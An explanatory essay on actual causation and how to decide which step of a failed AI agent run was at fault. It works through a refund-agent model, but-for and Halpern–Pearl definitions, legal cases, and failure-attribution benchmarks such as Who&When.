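# Deciding Which Step of a Process Was at Fault: Actual Causation, Counterfactual Tests and Human Judgments of Blame

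## What does it mean to say that one step was at fault?

When a process with many steps ends badly, people want to know which step was at fault. Courts have long asked this about accidents and crimes. Software developers now ask it about AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by taking actions (opening a file, searching a database, sending a payment) and reading the results. Each action is a step, and the recorded sequence of actions and observations is a trajectory, or run. Researchers who study agents use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the faulty step. Philosophers use an older term, "actual causation", for the relation between a particular outcome and the particular events that caused it.

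Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and a customer complains that they received the wrong amount. The reviewer who opens the record knows only that the refund was wrong. Three steps look suspicious. At step 2 the agent may have read an outdated refund policy. At step 4 it may have opened the wrong order. At step 6 it should have run a required check before paying, and there is no sign that it did. Closer reading will show which of these errors happened, but people may still disagree about which step was at fault, because more than one error may have happened and because people mean different things by "at fault".

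### The refund example as a model

A structural causal model makes the example precise enough to argue about. It consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Four variables are enough here, each equal to 1 if its event happens and 0 if it does not.

| Variable | Event | Chance | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | agent reads an outdated policy (step 2) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
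| B | agent opens the wrong order (step 4) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | agent skips the required check (step 6) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| F | shop pays a wrong refund | from the equation | 1 | 1 |

The equation for the outcome is F = (A or B) and C. An outdated policy or a wrong order will spoil the refund unless the agent runs the check, which catches either mistake. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) compares the equals sign in such an equation to an assignment in a programming language, because the values on the right determine the value on the left, not the other way round.

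A, B and C take their values from circumstances outside the model, such as which file a search returned first. The three chances apply to those circumstances and are independent of one another. Halpern prefers this to putting probabilities in the equations, because definitions of causation become complicated when the equations are uncertain. A complete setting of the outside circumstances is called a context, and it gives every variable exactly one value. Runs 1 and 2 are two contexts of the same model.

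The model is useful for answering "what if" questions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value, leaving the other equations alone and solving again. Suppose the reviewer of run 1 wonders what would have happened if the agent had also opened the wrong order. She sets B to 1. A and C keep the value 1, so F = (1 or 1) and 1, which is 1, and the customer still gets a wrong refund. It might be a different wrong amount, but she can't tell because the model has no variable for the amount.

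Striking out the equation matters more when a variable has causes inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, on which the knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If some outside means forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare while the knob stays on high. Setting a variable this way changes its effects but not its causes. Likewise, if a colleague had corrected the wrong refund by hand, it would not follow that the agent had read the current policy.

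Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that defining actual causation with a causal model is not circular, because the model's equations describe what interventions would do, whatever actually happened. The refund equation is the same in run 1, in run 2 and on a day when every customer gets the right amount. B appears in it even for run 1, where the agent opened the right order. The equation alone therefore can't identify the cause of a particular wrong refund. That requires a further definition that uses both the equations and the actual values.

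They also point out that the choice of variables is partly a matter of judgment, although once a modeler has chosen them, which equations are correct is a matter of fact. They imagine a serious road accident. A traffic engineer blames the bad design of the road, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate any of them. The refund model has no variable for the employee who left the old policy in the folder, so that employee cannot be a cause in it. Halpern considers this dependence on the model a merit, because it turns the dispute into one about which model better represents the world. That seems right, but it also means that the analyst's initial list of candidate causes limits how good the verdict can be.

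### Cause, breach and responsibility

Asking whether a step was "at fault" combines three questions, and reviewers who don't separate them can argue for a long time even when they agree on all the facts.

One question is whether the step was a cause, meaning that it helped to bring about this wrong refund. Another is whether it was a breach, meaning that it broke a rule or fell below a standard. A reviewer can settle the second question by comparing the step with the rulebook, without knowing how the run ended. In the refund model, the agent skips the check but makes neither of the other mistakes in 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 33.6%, of its runs. All of these runs contain a breach, but none ends in a wrong refund. A step can also be a cause without being a breach. If the shop told its agent to follow whatever policy it found in the folder, then reading the outdated one broke no rule, even if it led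 to a wrong refund.

Halpern treats causation as all or nothing, but a step's responsibility for an outcome comes in degrees. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory under his definition, yet each seems less responsible for it than a voter in a 6–5 win. Blame also depends on what the person who acted knew or should have known.

Lawyers have had to keep these questions apart because money and liberty depend on the answers. Moore (2009) writes in *Causation and Responsibility* that in tort and contract law we are liable only for harms we "have caused by the actions that breach our legal duties". A claimant therefore has to show both a breach and a causal link to the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the conventional view in English-speaking legal systems further divides causation into cause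 in fact, which courts usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and "proximate" or legal cause. In *Regina v. Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal would kill her. The stabbing clearly contributed to her death, but whether he legally caused it depends on the doctrines of proximate cause. Scholars dispute whether those doctrines reflect a fact about causation or a policy about whom to hold liable.

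Wright and Puppe (2016) find that causal language in law is ambiguous between the factual question of what caused an outcome and the normative question of who is responsible for it. They recommend using causal words only for the factual question and arguing separately about responsibility. The same advice applies to agents. A reviewer who writes "step 6 caused the failure" because step 6 broke a rule has identified a violation without showing that it caused the failure.

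### This refund or refunds in general

"Skipping checks leads to errors" is a general causal claim about a kind of step and a kind of outcome, and it is true of the refund agent. "Skipping the check caused this customer's wrong refund" is a claim of actual causation, about one event on one occasion. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that claims of actual causation depend on what actually happened, and that people typically make them after the fact. Philosophers also call these two kinds of causation type and token causation.

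The general claims follow from the refund model by arithmetic. If the agent is forced to skip the check on every run, 58% of runs end in a wrong refund, because at least one of the other slips occurs that often (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). If it is forced to run the check, none do. An outdated policy raises the chance of a wrong refund from 24% to 80%, and a wrong order raises it from 32% to 80%. These figures describe the agent and stay the same whichever run the reviewer is examining. But in run 1 the agent opened the right order, so the tendency of wrong orders to produce wrong refunds does not help explain that customer's complaint.

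A common measure of causal strength is the chance of an outcome with the cause minus its chance without the cause, such as 80% minus 32%. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that theories built on such differences deliberately leave aside which cause was active in a particular case. Refining the percentages cannot settle this, because it is a fact about a single run.

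A claim about what caused a particular event can also be true when the corresponding general claim is false. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples. In one, someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. In the other, a golfer hits a ball into a tree and it rebounds into the hole. The reach caused the stain and the shot into the tree caused the hole-in-one, though reaching for cigarettes does not generally stain carpets and hitting trees does not generally produce holes-in-one. A general claim can even be true without any instances. For example, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, though nobody has ever done it.

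General knowledge is still useful to the reviewer, who believes that the check would have caught the error because such checks usually do. In *From Type to Token*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) describe the population as scaffolding for knowledge of the individual case and deny that it is part of the causal fact. They complain that researchers mostly use structural causal models to estimate averages, in which the individual disappears, but they grant that fixing the outside circumstances at one person's actual values gives the effect for that person. The refund example requires only that we average over the contexts to assess the general claim and fix the context to assess the particular one.

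### From a failed run to a faulty step

At first the reviewer knows only that the refund was wrong (F = 1). Three combinations of slips fit. The probabilities are about 48% that the agent read the outdated policy and skipped the check, 31% that it opened the wrong order and skipped the check, and 21% that it did all three. The agent skipped the check in every case, but it does so on 80% of all runs, including good ones. Suppose the record then shows that this was run 2. The reviewer now knows every slip but still doesn't know which of them made the run fail.

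Real runs are longer, and their faults are harder to locate. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents took about 64 turns per task. An ordinary program often stops where it breaks, but an agent can fail silently (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026), and the effects of an early bad decision may appear many steps later. Most steps in a failed run are sound when taken one at a time, and the steps that look bad are often the wrong ones to suspect. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, show a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the agent's browser to an irrelevant page. The agent's later attempts to recover also went wrong. A reviewer who scores each step separately will tend to pick one of those attempts and overlook the click. *Error-Propagation Modeling for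 Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the final symptom, where the failure becomes visible, from the decisive step, and allows that several steps in one run may be decisive.

More records do not always help. Zhang constructs a case in which an agent chooses between two actions, 1 and 0, after detecting the result of a coin flip that the log omits. The agent always plays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and it always succeeds. The same log could come from either of two worlds. In the first, action 1 would always succeed and action 0 would fail on heads. In the second, action 0 would always succeed and action 1 would fail on tails. On average, action 1 is the better choice in the first world and the worse choice in the second. More logs of this agent would not show which world it is in, because it never plays 0 on heads or 1 on tails.

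### What people need the answer for

The most obvious use of finding the step at fault is repair. The refund agent pays a wrong refund on 46.4% of its runs. A current policy in the folder would bring that down to 24%, and a reliable order lookup would bring it down to 32%. A check that the agent cannot skip would bring it to zero. Those are general figures about future runs, and engineers rarely have them in advance. They have a handful of failures, and they decide where to start looking by singling out steps in those failures. If they pick the most visible step, the payment, they will rewrite a part of the system that correctly paid the amount it received.

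The problem is sharper when developers use a failed run to train a model. In reinforcement learning, they train a model by rewarding good results, and for agents the reward often comes only at the end of the run. Common methods then apply one signal to every step, so when the refund agent fails, training discourages its sound steps along with its mistakes. *GEAR* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, in which training reinforces harmful steps because the run happened to succeed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, trained a model to diagnose errors in its own finished runs. They separately estimated how much harm each type of error does, using the outcomes of many runs. Their agent succeeded on 91% of a set of text-based household tasks, compared with about 81% for a rival method that started from the same diagnosis-trained model but did not use diagnoses to assign penalties.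 On much shorter question-answering tasks the rival did slightly better, so the gain from finding the faulty step seems to depend on the run having enough steps to make the fault hard to locate.

The particular case matters most when we hold someone responsible. In Hitchcock's standard example, a girl named Suzy throws a stone and breaks a window. Her parents must pay because her throw broke that window, regardless of what stones generally do to windows. Similarly, the shop can fairly hold the employee who left the old policy in the folder responsible for a customer's wrong refund only if that policy played a part in the refund. A chart of how often old policies lead to errors does not establish that it did.

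## Would correcting this step have prevented the failure?

A simple way to test whether a step caused a failure is to imagine the run without it. If the failure would not have happened without that step, the step is a but-for cause. Courts usually use this test to decide cause in fact, and a claimant who cannot meet it normally loses, however badly the defendant behaved.

The standard English case is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, from the late 1960s. Three night watchmen drank tea that contained arsenic and went to a hospital, vomiting. The doctor on duty did not see them and told a nurse to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men died within hours. The judge found the doctor negligent but dismissed the widow's claim, because even if the doctor had examined and admitted the man, the hospital would in all probability not have found the poison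 and given the antidote in time.

The judge replaced the mistake with a competent examination, then worked out what the hospital would have done next and how long it would have taken. Anyone who applies the but-for test to an agent's run must likewise decide what replaces the faulty step and what would have happened next. Reviewers who decide differently can blame different steps in the same record, and they often don't say what they decided.

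### From several causes to one

In run 1 the agent read an outdated policy (A) and skipped the required check (C) but opened the right order. Setting A to 0 gives F = (0 or 0) and 1, which is 0. Setting C to 0 gives F = (1 or 0) and 0, which is also 0. Correcting either slip would have prevented the wrong refund, so both are but-for causes, and the test does not rank them. If the model had a variable for the customer's request, that would be a but-for cause too, because the shop only refunds customers who ask.

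In run 2 the agent also opened the wrong order (B), and the test gives too few causes. Correcting A leaves F = (0 or 1) and 1, which is 1, and correcting B also leaves F at 1. Only correcting C brings F to 0. The agent read the same outdated policy in both runs, but in run 2 the test no longer counts that error as a cause because the agent made another mistake. This is hard to accept, and it can happen whenever two errors were each enough for the outcome.

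Researchers who study agents have mostly worried about finding too many causes for a failure, so they add a rule for choosing one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that several later papers repeat. They wrote it for Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Three experts read the logs and marked one agent and one step as responsible for each failure.

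A run has Z = 1 if it fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. To test an agent's mistake at step t of a failed run, we keep everything before t as it was and replace the action at t with a correct one. If the modified run has Z = 0, the mistake is a decisive error. When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the label. In run 1, A and C are both decisive errors, so the label is A.

The definition also includes a clause that the actions after step t are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The verdict on run 2 depends on this clause.

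### What happens after the corrected step?

There are at least three ways to continue a run after correcting one step. The later slips can stay as recorded, the later steps can all become correct, or the same agent can carry on from the corrected state and do whatever it does. For run 2 they give these results:

| Step corrected | Later slips stay as recorded | Later steps all become correct | Same agent carries on |
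|---|---|---|---|
| A (step 2) | fails | succeeds | succeeds with chance 0.76 |
| B (step 4) | fails | succeeds | succeeds with chance 0.20 |
| C (step 6) | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds with chance 1.00 |
| Earliest step that passes | C | A | depends on the chance required |

**Later slips stay as recorded.** This is the calculation from the refund equation, and only C passes the test. *CORRECT* (2025) credits its definition of a decisive error to Zhang and colleagues but describes the modified run only as the original run with one step replaced. Read literally, that description makes C the decisive error, whereas Zhang and colleagues' wording makes it A.

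The frozen reading works in the refund model because the model separates the agent's slips from their effects. Correcting A leaves B and C unchanged, but the payment still responds to the correction. An ordinary log doesn't separate slips from effects. If the agent typed the refund amount at step 7 and the reviewer freezes that step too, the same wrong amount goes out whatever she corrects earlier. And if the agent had opened a different page at step 4, the clicks recorded at step 5 might not match anything on that page. To use this reading on a real run, someone has to decide which later actions were reactions to the corrected step and which were new mistakes.

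**If all later steps become correct**, A, B and C all pass. Correcting A leads to a flawless run. After correcting B, the agent still has the outdated policy, but it runs the check at step 6 and catches the problem. The earliest-step rule therefore selects A.

Harmless steps also pass this test. Suppose the agent greeted the customer at step 1. If the reviewer substitutes a different greeting and makes every later step correct, the customer gets the right refund. Steps 3 and 5 pass in the same way. To exclude these steps, the reviewer needs a separate account of what a mistake is. Zhang and colleagues restrict the test to actions "deemed a mistake", such as wrong reasoning, but they let the annotator decide which actions are mistakes.

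Under that restriction, the counterfactual test adds almost nothing, because the "earliest decisive error" is always the first mistake, assuming that correct actions reliably complete the task. Every step before the first mistake was correct, so none of them is eligible. If the reviewer corrects the first mistake and every later step, the whole run is correct and succeeds, so the first mistake always passes the test. This is true even if the agent noticed and repaired that mistake two steps later. The result follows from Zhang and colleagues' wording, but they surely did not intend it, since they write that a run may contain mistakes that do not lead to its failure.

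*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* gives a fuller account of what counts as a mistake. In it, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a step as an error if it meets three conditions: the agent must commit to a decision rather than passively read something, the decision must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it must lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the third condition would rule out recovery, but they also count recoveries, so they must mean something weaker. The first two conditions matter for the refund agent, because opening a policy file is arguably a passive read, and relying on the file was reasonable if nothing marked it as outdated. On this account, the first mistake in run 2 may well be opening the wrong order.

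Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, keep the earliest-step rule but let the agents and their environment continue "under the same policies" after the corrected action. For the refund agent, this means drawing the later slips again at random. Correcting A puts the agent in the same position as on any run with a current policy, so it succeeds with probability 0.76. Correcting B leaves it with the outdated policy, so it succeeds only if it runs the check, which it does with probability 0.20. Correcting C guarantees success.

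These figures should be compared with the agent's chance of success when it resumes without any correction, which is 0.20 after either step 2 or step 4. Correcting A raises that chance by 0.56, while correcting B doesn't change it. A reviewer who corrected B, ran the agent once and saw a correct refund might well blame B, even though the refund was correct because the agent happened to run the check that time.

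An agent that samples its actions can succeed on one continuation and fail on another from the same point, though Xia and colleagues write as if only one outcome were possible. Suppose the reviewer corrects each step of run 2 separately, lets the agent continue once from each correction, and names the earliest step whose continuation succeeds. From the same record, she has a 76% chance of naming A, about 5% of naming B and about 19% of naming C. Repeating the continuations removes the luck, but she must then choose how high a success rate to require. If she requires more than 50%, A and C pass and she names A, but if she requires 90%, only C passes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated continuations on coding tasks and found that the chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps that language models had labeled as first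 mistakes.

Evidence on how agents behave suggests that it is optimistic to assume later steps become correct once an earlier one is corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. Wang and colleagues also judged that returning an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping. They based these judgments on the logs and did not re-run the agents, but the findings make it doubtful that correcting one step would usually make all the later ones correct.

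### What replaces the faulty step?

In practice a slip can have several possible corrections, not just the obvious one used so far, and the choice can change the result of the test. Instead of opening the wrong order, the agent could have opened the right one, opened none, or stopped and asked a supervisor. In run 2, with the skipped check left as recorded, opening the right order would not prevent the failure because the policy would still be outdated, so B fails the test. Asking a supervisor would prevent the failure if the supervisor looked at the whole case before any money went out, so B passes with that correction.

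A reviewer can also correct a second error while correcting the first. At step 4, for example, the reviewer might have the agent open the right order, notice that its date is later than the policy's, and go back for the current policy. That would be sensible behavior, but it corrects A as well as B. The opposite error is to choose a replacement that is too weak. If the agent in run 1 had read no policy and guessed the amount, the refund would probably have been wrong anyway, and the outdated policy would appear not to matter. The refund model doesn't distinguish these alternatives because A = 0 stands for whichever one the modeler had in mind.

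The published definitions also differ on what may replace the original step. Zhang and colleagues require a "correct" action, with the quotation marks in the original. Xia and colleagues assume an imaginary oracle that always supplies the ideal action, though in practice their language-model judge reasons about the result of the replacement without running it. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) accepts any replacement of a similar size, and defines the root cause as the earliest step for which some such replacement leads to success after the agent generates the later steps again.

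"Some replacement" is a very weak requirement when the agent often succeeds anyway. The refund agent pays the right amount on 53.6% of fresh runs. If the reviewer swaps one greeting for another at step 1 and tries a few continuations, she will soon get a success, and the greeting will count as the root cause. Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this by finding a successful attempt at the same problem and testing only the steps where the failed attempt departs from it. This comparison should exclude most harmless steps, but it is not part of their definition.

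*DeFA* (2026) requires the language model that picks the root cause to assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point, as well as whether the run would have succeeded from the corrected state. If the shop's folder held only the old policy, the agent could not have read the current one at step 2, though it could perhaps have noticed the date and asked. The judge in *Barnett* reasoned similarly when he compared the doctor's conduct with that of a competent doctor on the same morning, who would not have known about the arsenic either. For most purposes, the best replacement is probably the smallest feasible change that removes the mistake, since a larger change makes it unclear which part prevented the failure.

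### Why the earliest step?

Even when everyone agrees on what would replace each step and how the process would then continue, there can be several steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. Zhang and colleagues then treat the earliest error as the principal cause, a convention that gives a single answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adopts this convention explicitly to match the benchmark's annotation protocol. Zhu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that later steps that could also be repaired are consequences of the first one.

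There is some evidence that an early error causes later ones. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of the difference may be because hard stretches of a task produce several mistakes in a row.

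This is still only a suspicion, and it is false in the refund example because the three slips are independent. The earliest-step rule selects A in run 1 only because step 2 comes before step 6.

Recovery is a bigger problem for the rule. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests alert the agent, and 19% in computer use. So when a run fails, the first mistake may be one the agent had already corrected.

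*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Who&When benchmark. A team of agents had to find information in some documents. At step 3, the web-browsing agent could not access the documents, and Who&When marks that step as the decisive error. But the coordinating agent later switched to a file-handling agent, which gave the team another way to get the information. At step 33, the file-handling agent tried to read a file from a path that did not exist, although it had saved the document elsewhere. The team never recovered from that error, so Barke and colleagues label step 33 instead.

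Barke and colleagues' own benchmark has 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task. Annotators mark every failure in a run and then choose the critical one, which the paper describes in one place as the first "unrecoverable" failure and in another as the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover". In run 2, the agent never recovers from reading the outdated policy (A), so A is critical under the second description. But A was recoverable, because the check at step 6 would have caught it. Under the first description, the critical failure is C, assuming the payment follows immediately. Both descriptions give the same answer for the missing file, but annotators using different ones would choose different steps for the refund.

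Other researchers have moved further from the earliest step:

- *SearchAuditor* (2026), which audits agents that search for information, looks for the earliest point at which the path to failure is established and later errors mostly continue it. It also requires the label to fall on something the agent wrote, never on a tool's output. If a search tool returned the old policy, the label would go to the agent's decision to run the search or accept the result.
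- DeFA compares how directly each qualifying step explains the failure. In one of its examples the errors run from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and it selects step 16.
- *ToolAnchor* (2026), which selects steps in order to train agents, warns against a "First Mistake" trap and a "Final Mistake" trap. It prefers a decision that would redirect many later steps if it changed.

ToolAnchor has a different purpose from the others. It looks for good places to practice, which need not be where the run went wrong. SearchAuditor and DeFA address the same question as Zhang and colleagues, but DeFA can give a different answer from theirs even when the facts in the log are not in dispute.

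### The error, the loss of recovery and the first sign

A single label also hides how a failure develops. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents, covering 89 tasks and 21 combinations of a model with the software that operates it. They marked three moments in each run: the decisive error, the step after which they saw no successful recovery, and the first visible sign that something was wrong. They define the decisive error in hindsight as the one that determined the failure, and it need not be the first error. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked them.

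The median decisive error came at step 7, the median loss of recovery around step 12 and the median first sign around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Within each run, the median gap between the error and the loss of recovery was one step, even though the two medians are about five steps apart, so agents typically had little time to save themselves. About 39% of runs had no gap, while 239 runs had a gap of more than ten steps. The models date from 2025, so newer agents may well behave differently.

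In one of these runs, the agent had to enter a code repository before building a website. Its command to do so failed at step 2 without printing an error, and the agent assumed it was in the right place. By step 6 it had committed to building the site in the wrong directory. The first visible error came at step 23, when a command reported that there was no repository there. A reviewer who started from that error would be starting 21 steps after the command that failed.

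Yet recovery may not have become impossible at step 6, since the agent could presumably have moved its files at step 10 or step 20. Zhao and colleagues say that "unrecoverable" means only that they observed no recovery. Their second moment therefore records only what the agent did on that occasion. Estimating how likely it was to recover from a given step would require letting it continue from there many times. Zhao and colleagues also studied 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one error, so an error followed by failure did not necessarily make failure inevitable.

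Two reasonable ways of labeling the faulty step can pick different steps in the same run. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end. For 88 runs from Who&When, they compared the origin with the decisive step that the benchmark's human annotators marked. The two were the same step in 40 runs. The origin was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11.

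When the failure originated before the human-labeled step, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents merely acted on it at the labeled step. In most cases where the origin came later, the labeled step was a real error that the agents had repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. These later cases would be expected if human annotators sometimes marked the first mistake regardless of whether it mattered. Wang and colleagues used a language model for all their annotations and report no figure for its agreement with human annotators, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, although they checked the 11 later cases by hand.

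Some of the difference may also come from the human annotators' instructions. Under the formal definition, the step at fault is the earliest decisive error by any agent. Annotators following the guideline first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then choose one of that agent's steps. If one agent had read the outdated policy at step 2 and another had opened the wrong order at step 4, an annotator who thought the second mistake more serious would mark step 4, whereas the formal definition would still give step 2.

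Wang and colleagues found another problem by searching the text of all 184 runs, without relying on annotation. In 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the benchmark's label assigns the fault to an agent other than the coordinator. Correcting that agent's step might have let the team finish before the filter stopped the coordinator, or it might have changed nothing. A reviewer who considers only the agents' steps cannot identify the filter as a possible cause.

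Many failures may have no single faulty step. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In 8 of those 34, the second fault was in the surrounding software. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of the failed runs in their study went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, and they exclude these runs from their analysis of first mistakes. The Who&When guideline instead requires annotators to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

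## How does the Halpern–Pearl definition decide what was a cause?

The but-for test fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where one event brings about an outcome and stops another event from doing so. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause, and neither is his. Yet most people say that only Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

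Something similar can happen to an agent. In run 3 of the refund example, the agent reads the outdated policy at step 2 (A) and works out a wrong figure from it. At step 5 it overwrites that figure with another wrong one (R), perhaps copied from a different customer's case. It skips the check at step 6 (C), and the shop pays the second figure. The agent opened the right order this time, so we can leave B out. A further variable, D, is 1 if the policy's wrong figure is the one that goes forward for payment. The equations are:

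- D = A and not R
- F = (D or R) and C

In run 3, A, R and C are all 1, so D is 0 and F is 1. If the agent had not overwritten its first figure, D would have been 1 and the refund would still have been wrong. If it had read the current policy, the overwriting would still have made the refund wrong. Only the skipped check passes the but-for test. A reviewer who used only this test would not identify step 5 as a cause, although that step produced the amount the customer received.

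### Holding some facts fixed

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it ten years later. In the version he gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), an event or set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

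1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, W, such that if we hold W at its actual values and change X to some other value x′, φ does not happen.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

Condition 2 is written (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, which means that in model M and context u, setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false. The values w must be the ones W actually had. Here "the witness" means the variables in W, though Halpern also includes their values and x′. If the witness is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test still counts as a cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

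To test the overwriting in run 3, we hold D at its actual value of 0 and set R to 0. Then F = (0 or 0) and 1, which is 0, so R is a cause and D is its witness. To test the policy error, we set A to 0. R is still 1, so F is still 1, and holding C, D or R at its actual value makes no difference. A is therefore not a cause, nor is it part of a larger one. Changing A and R together would prevent the wrong refund, but R passes the test by itself, so the pair is not minimal. The causes in run 3 are the overwriting and the skipped check.

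The same method counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but not Billy's, once the model has variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. No actual fact we could hold fixed would make the bottle survive when Billy doesn't throw, because Suzy's rock did hit it.

In the imagined situation that makes R a cause, the agent works out a figure from the outdated policy and never overwrites it, yet the figure does not go forward for payment. The equation for D rules that out, so only an outside intervention could produce it. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that holding facts fixed seems ad hoc at first, and they defend it with the example of a loan decision. Suppose an applicant's gender affects both their salary and the lender's impression of their reliability, and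 both of these affect the decision. Someone who considers salary a legitimate factor, but not the lender's impression, will want to examine the two routes separately, and holding the impression fixed isolates the route through salary.

In run 3, holding D fixed also keeps the older error from getting through when the overwriting is removed. Halpern and Pass describe the definition as a but-for test conditional on some true fact. Here, given that the policy's figure did not go forward, the refund would have been right but for the overwriting. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) restates Halpern's definition in a logic of counterfactuals, without any search for facts to hold fixed. The two forms are equivalent when the model has no causal loops.

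The choice of test can have serious consequences. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a hypothetical bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. A better score would not have helped either, because the bank would never have looked at it. So under the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. But Alice did not actually fail a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed while changing her gender, she gets the loan, so under the Halpern–Pearl definition her gender was the cause.

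Some tools for diagnosing agents cite Halpern and Pearl but leave out this part of their definition. *CausalFlow* (2026), which is inspired by their account, gives a step a score of 1 if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success when all later steps are run again. Its test holds no later fact at its actual value, so it is a version of the but-for test. If the replacement for step 5 leaves the earlier figure alone and the agent skips the check again, the shop pays the policy's wrong figure and the overwriting scores 0. It would score 1 only if one of the replacements put in the right figure, or if the agent happened to run the check this time.

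### The earlier versions and the cost of searching

The 2001 and 2005 versions allow the reviewer to suppose things that did not happen. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, so that whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw. Supposing that Suzy doesn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, so these versions add a further test. With the candidate cause back in place, the outcome must still happen under the supposition, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because, if we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, and then return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of no, the bottle doesn't break. The policy error in run 3 fails in the same way when we return D to 0, so all three versions agree about that run.

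Halpern and Pearl revised the definition because of a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third guard loads and fires his own. In fact the first guard loads, the second doesn't fire, and the third loads and fires. The 2001 version counts the first guard's loading as a cause of death, because it allows us to suppose that the second guard fires and the third doesn't. The 2005 version requires that the outcome still happen when we make only some of the supposed changes. If we suppose only that the third guard doesn't fire, the prisoner lives, so the loading is not a cause. The 2015 version avoids the problem because it doesn't allow us to suppose that the second guard fired.

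Halpern proves that any event that is part of a cause under his 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. The reverse is false, and some of the extra causes are implausible. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 17–2. The earlier versions count the 17 supporters, but not the two opponents, as causes of the victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the earlier versions count the two opponents as causes too, while the 2015 version does not. The earlier versions include them because, if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, a switch by one opponent as well would have produced a tie.

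It also makes causes easier to compute, though not easy:

| Version | Values the other variables may take | Extra test | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | any | outcome survives all the supposed changes | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
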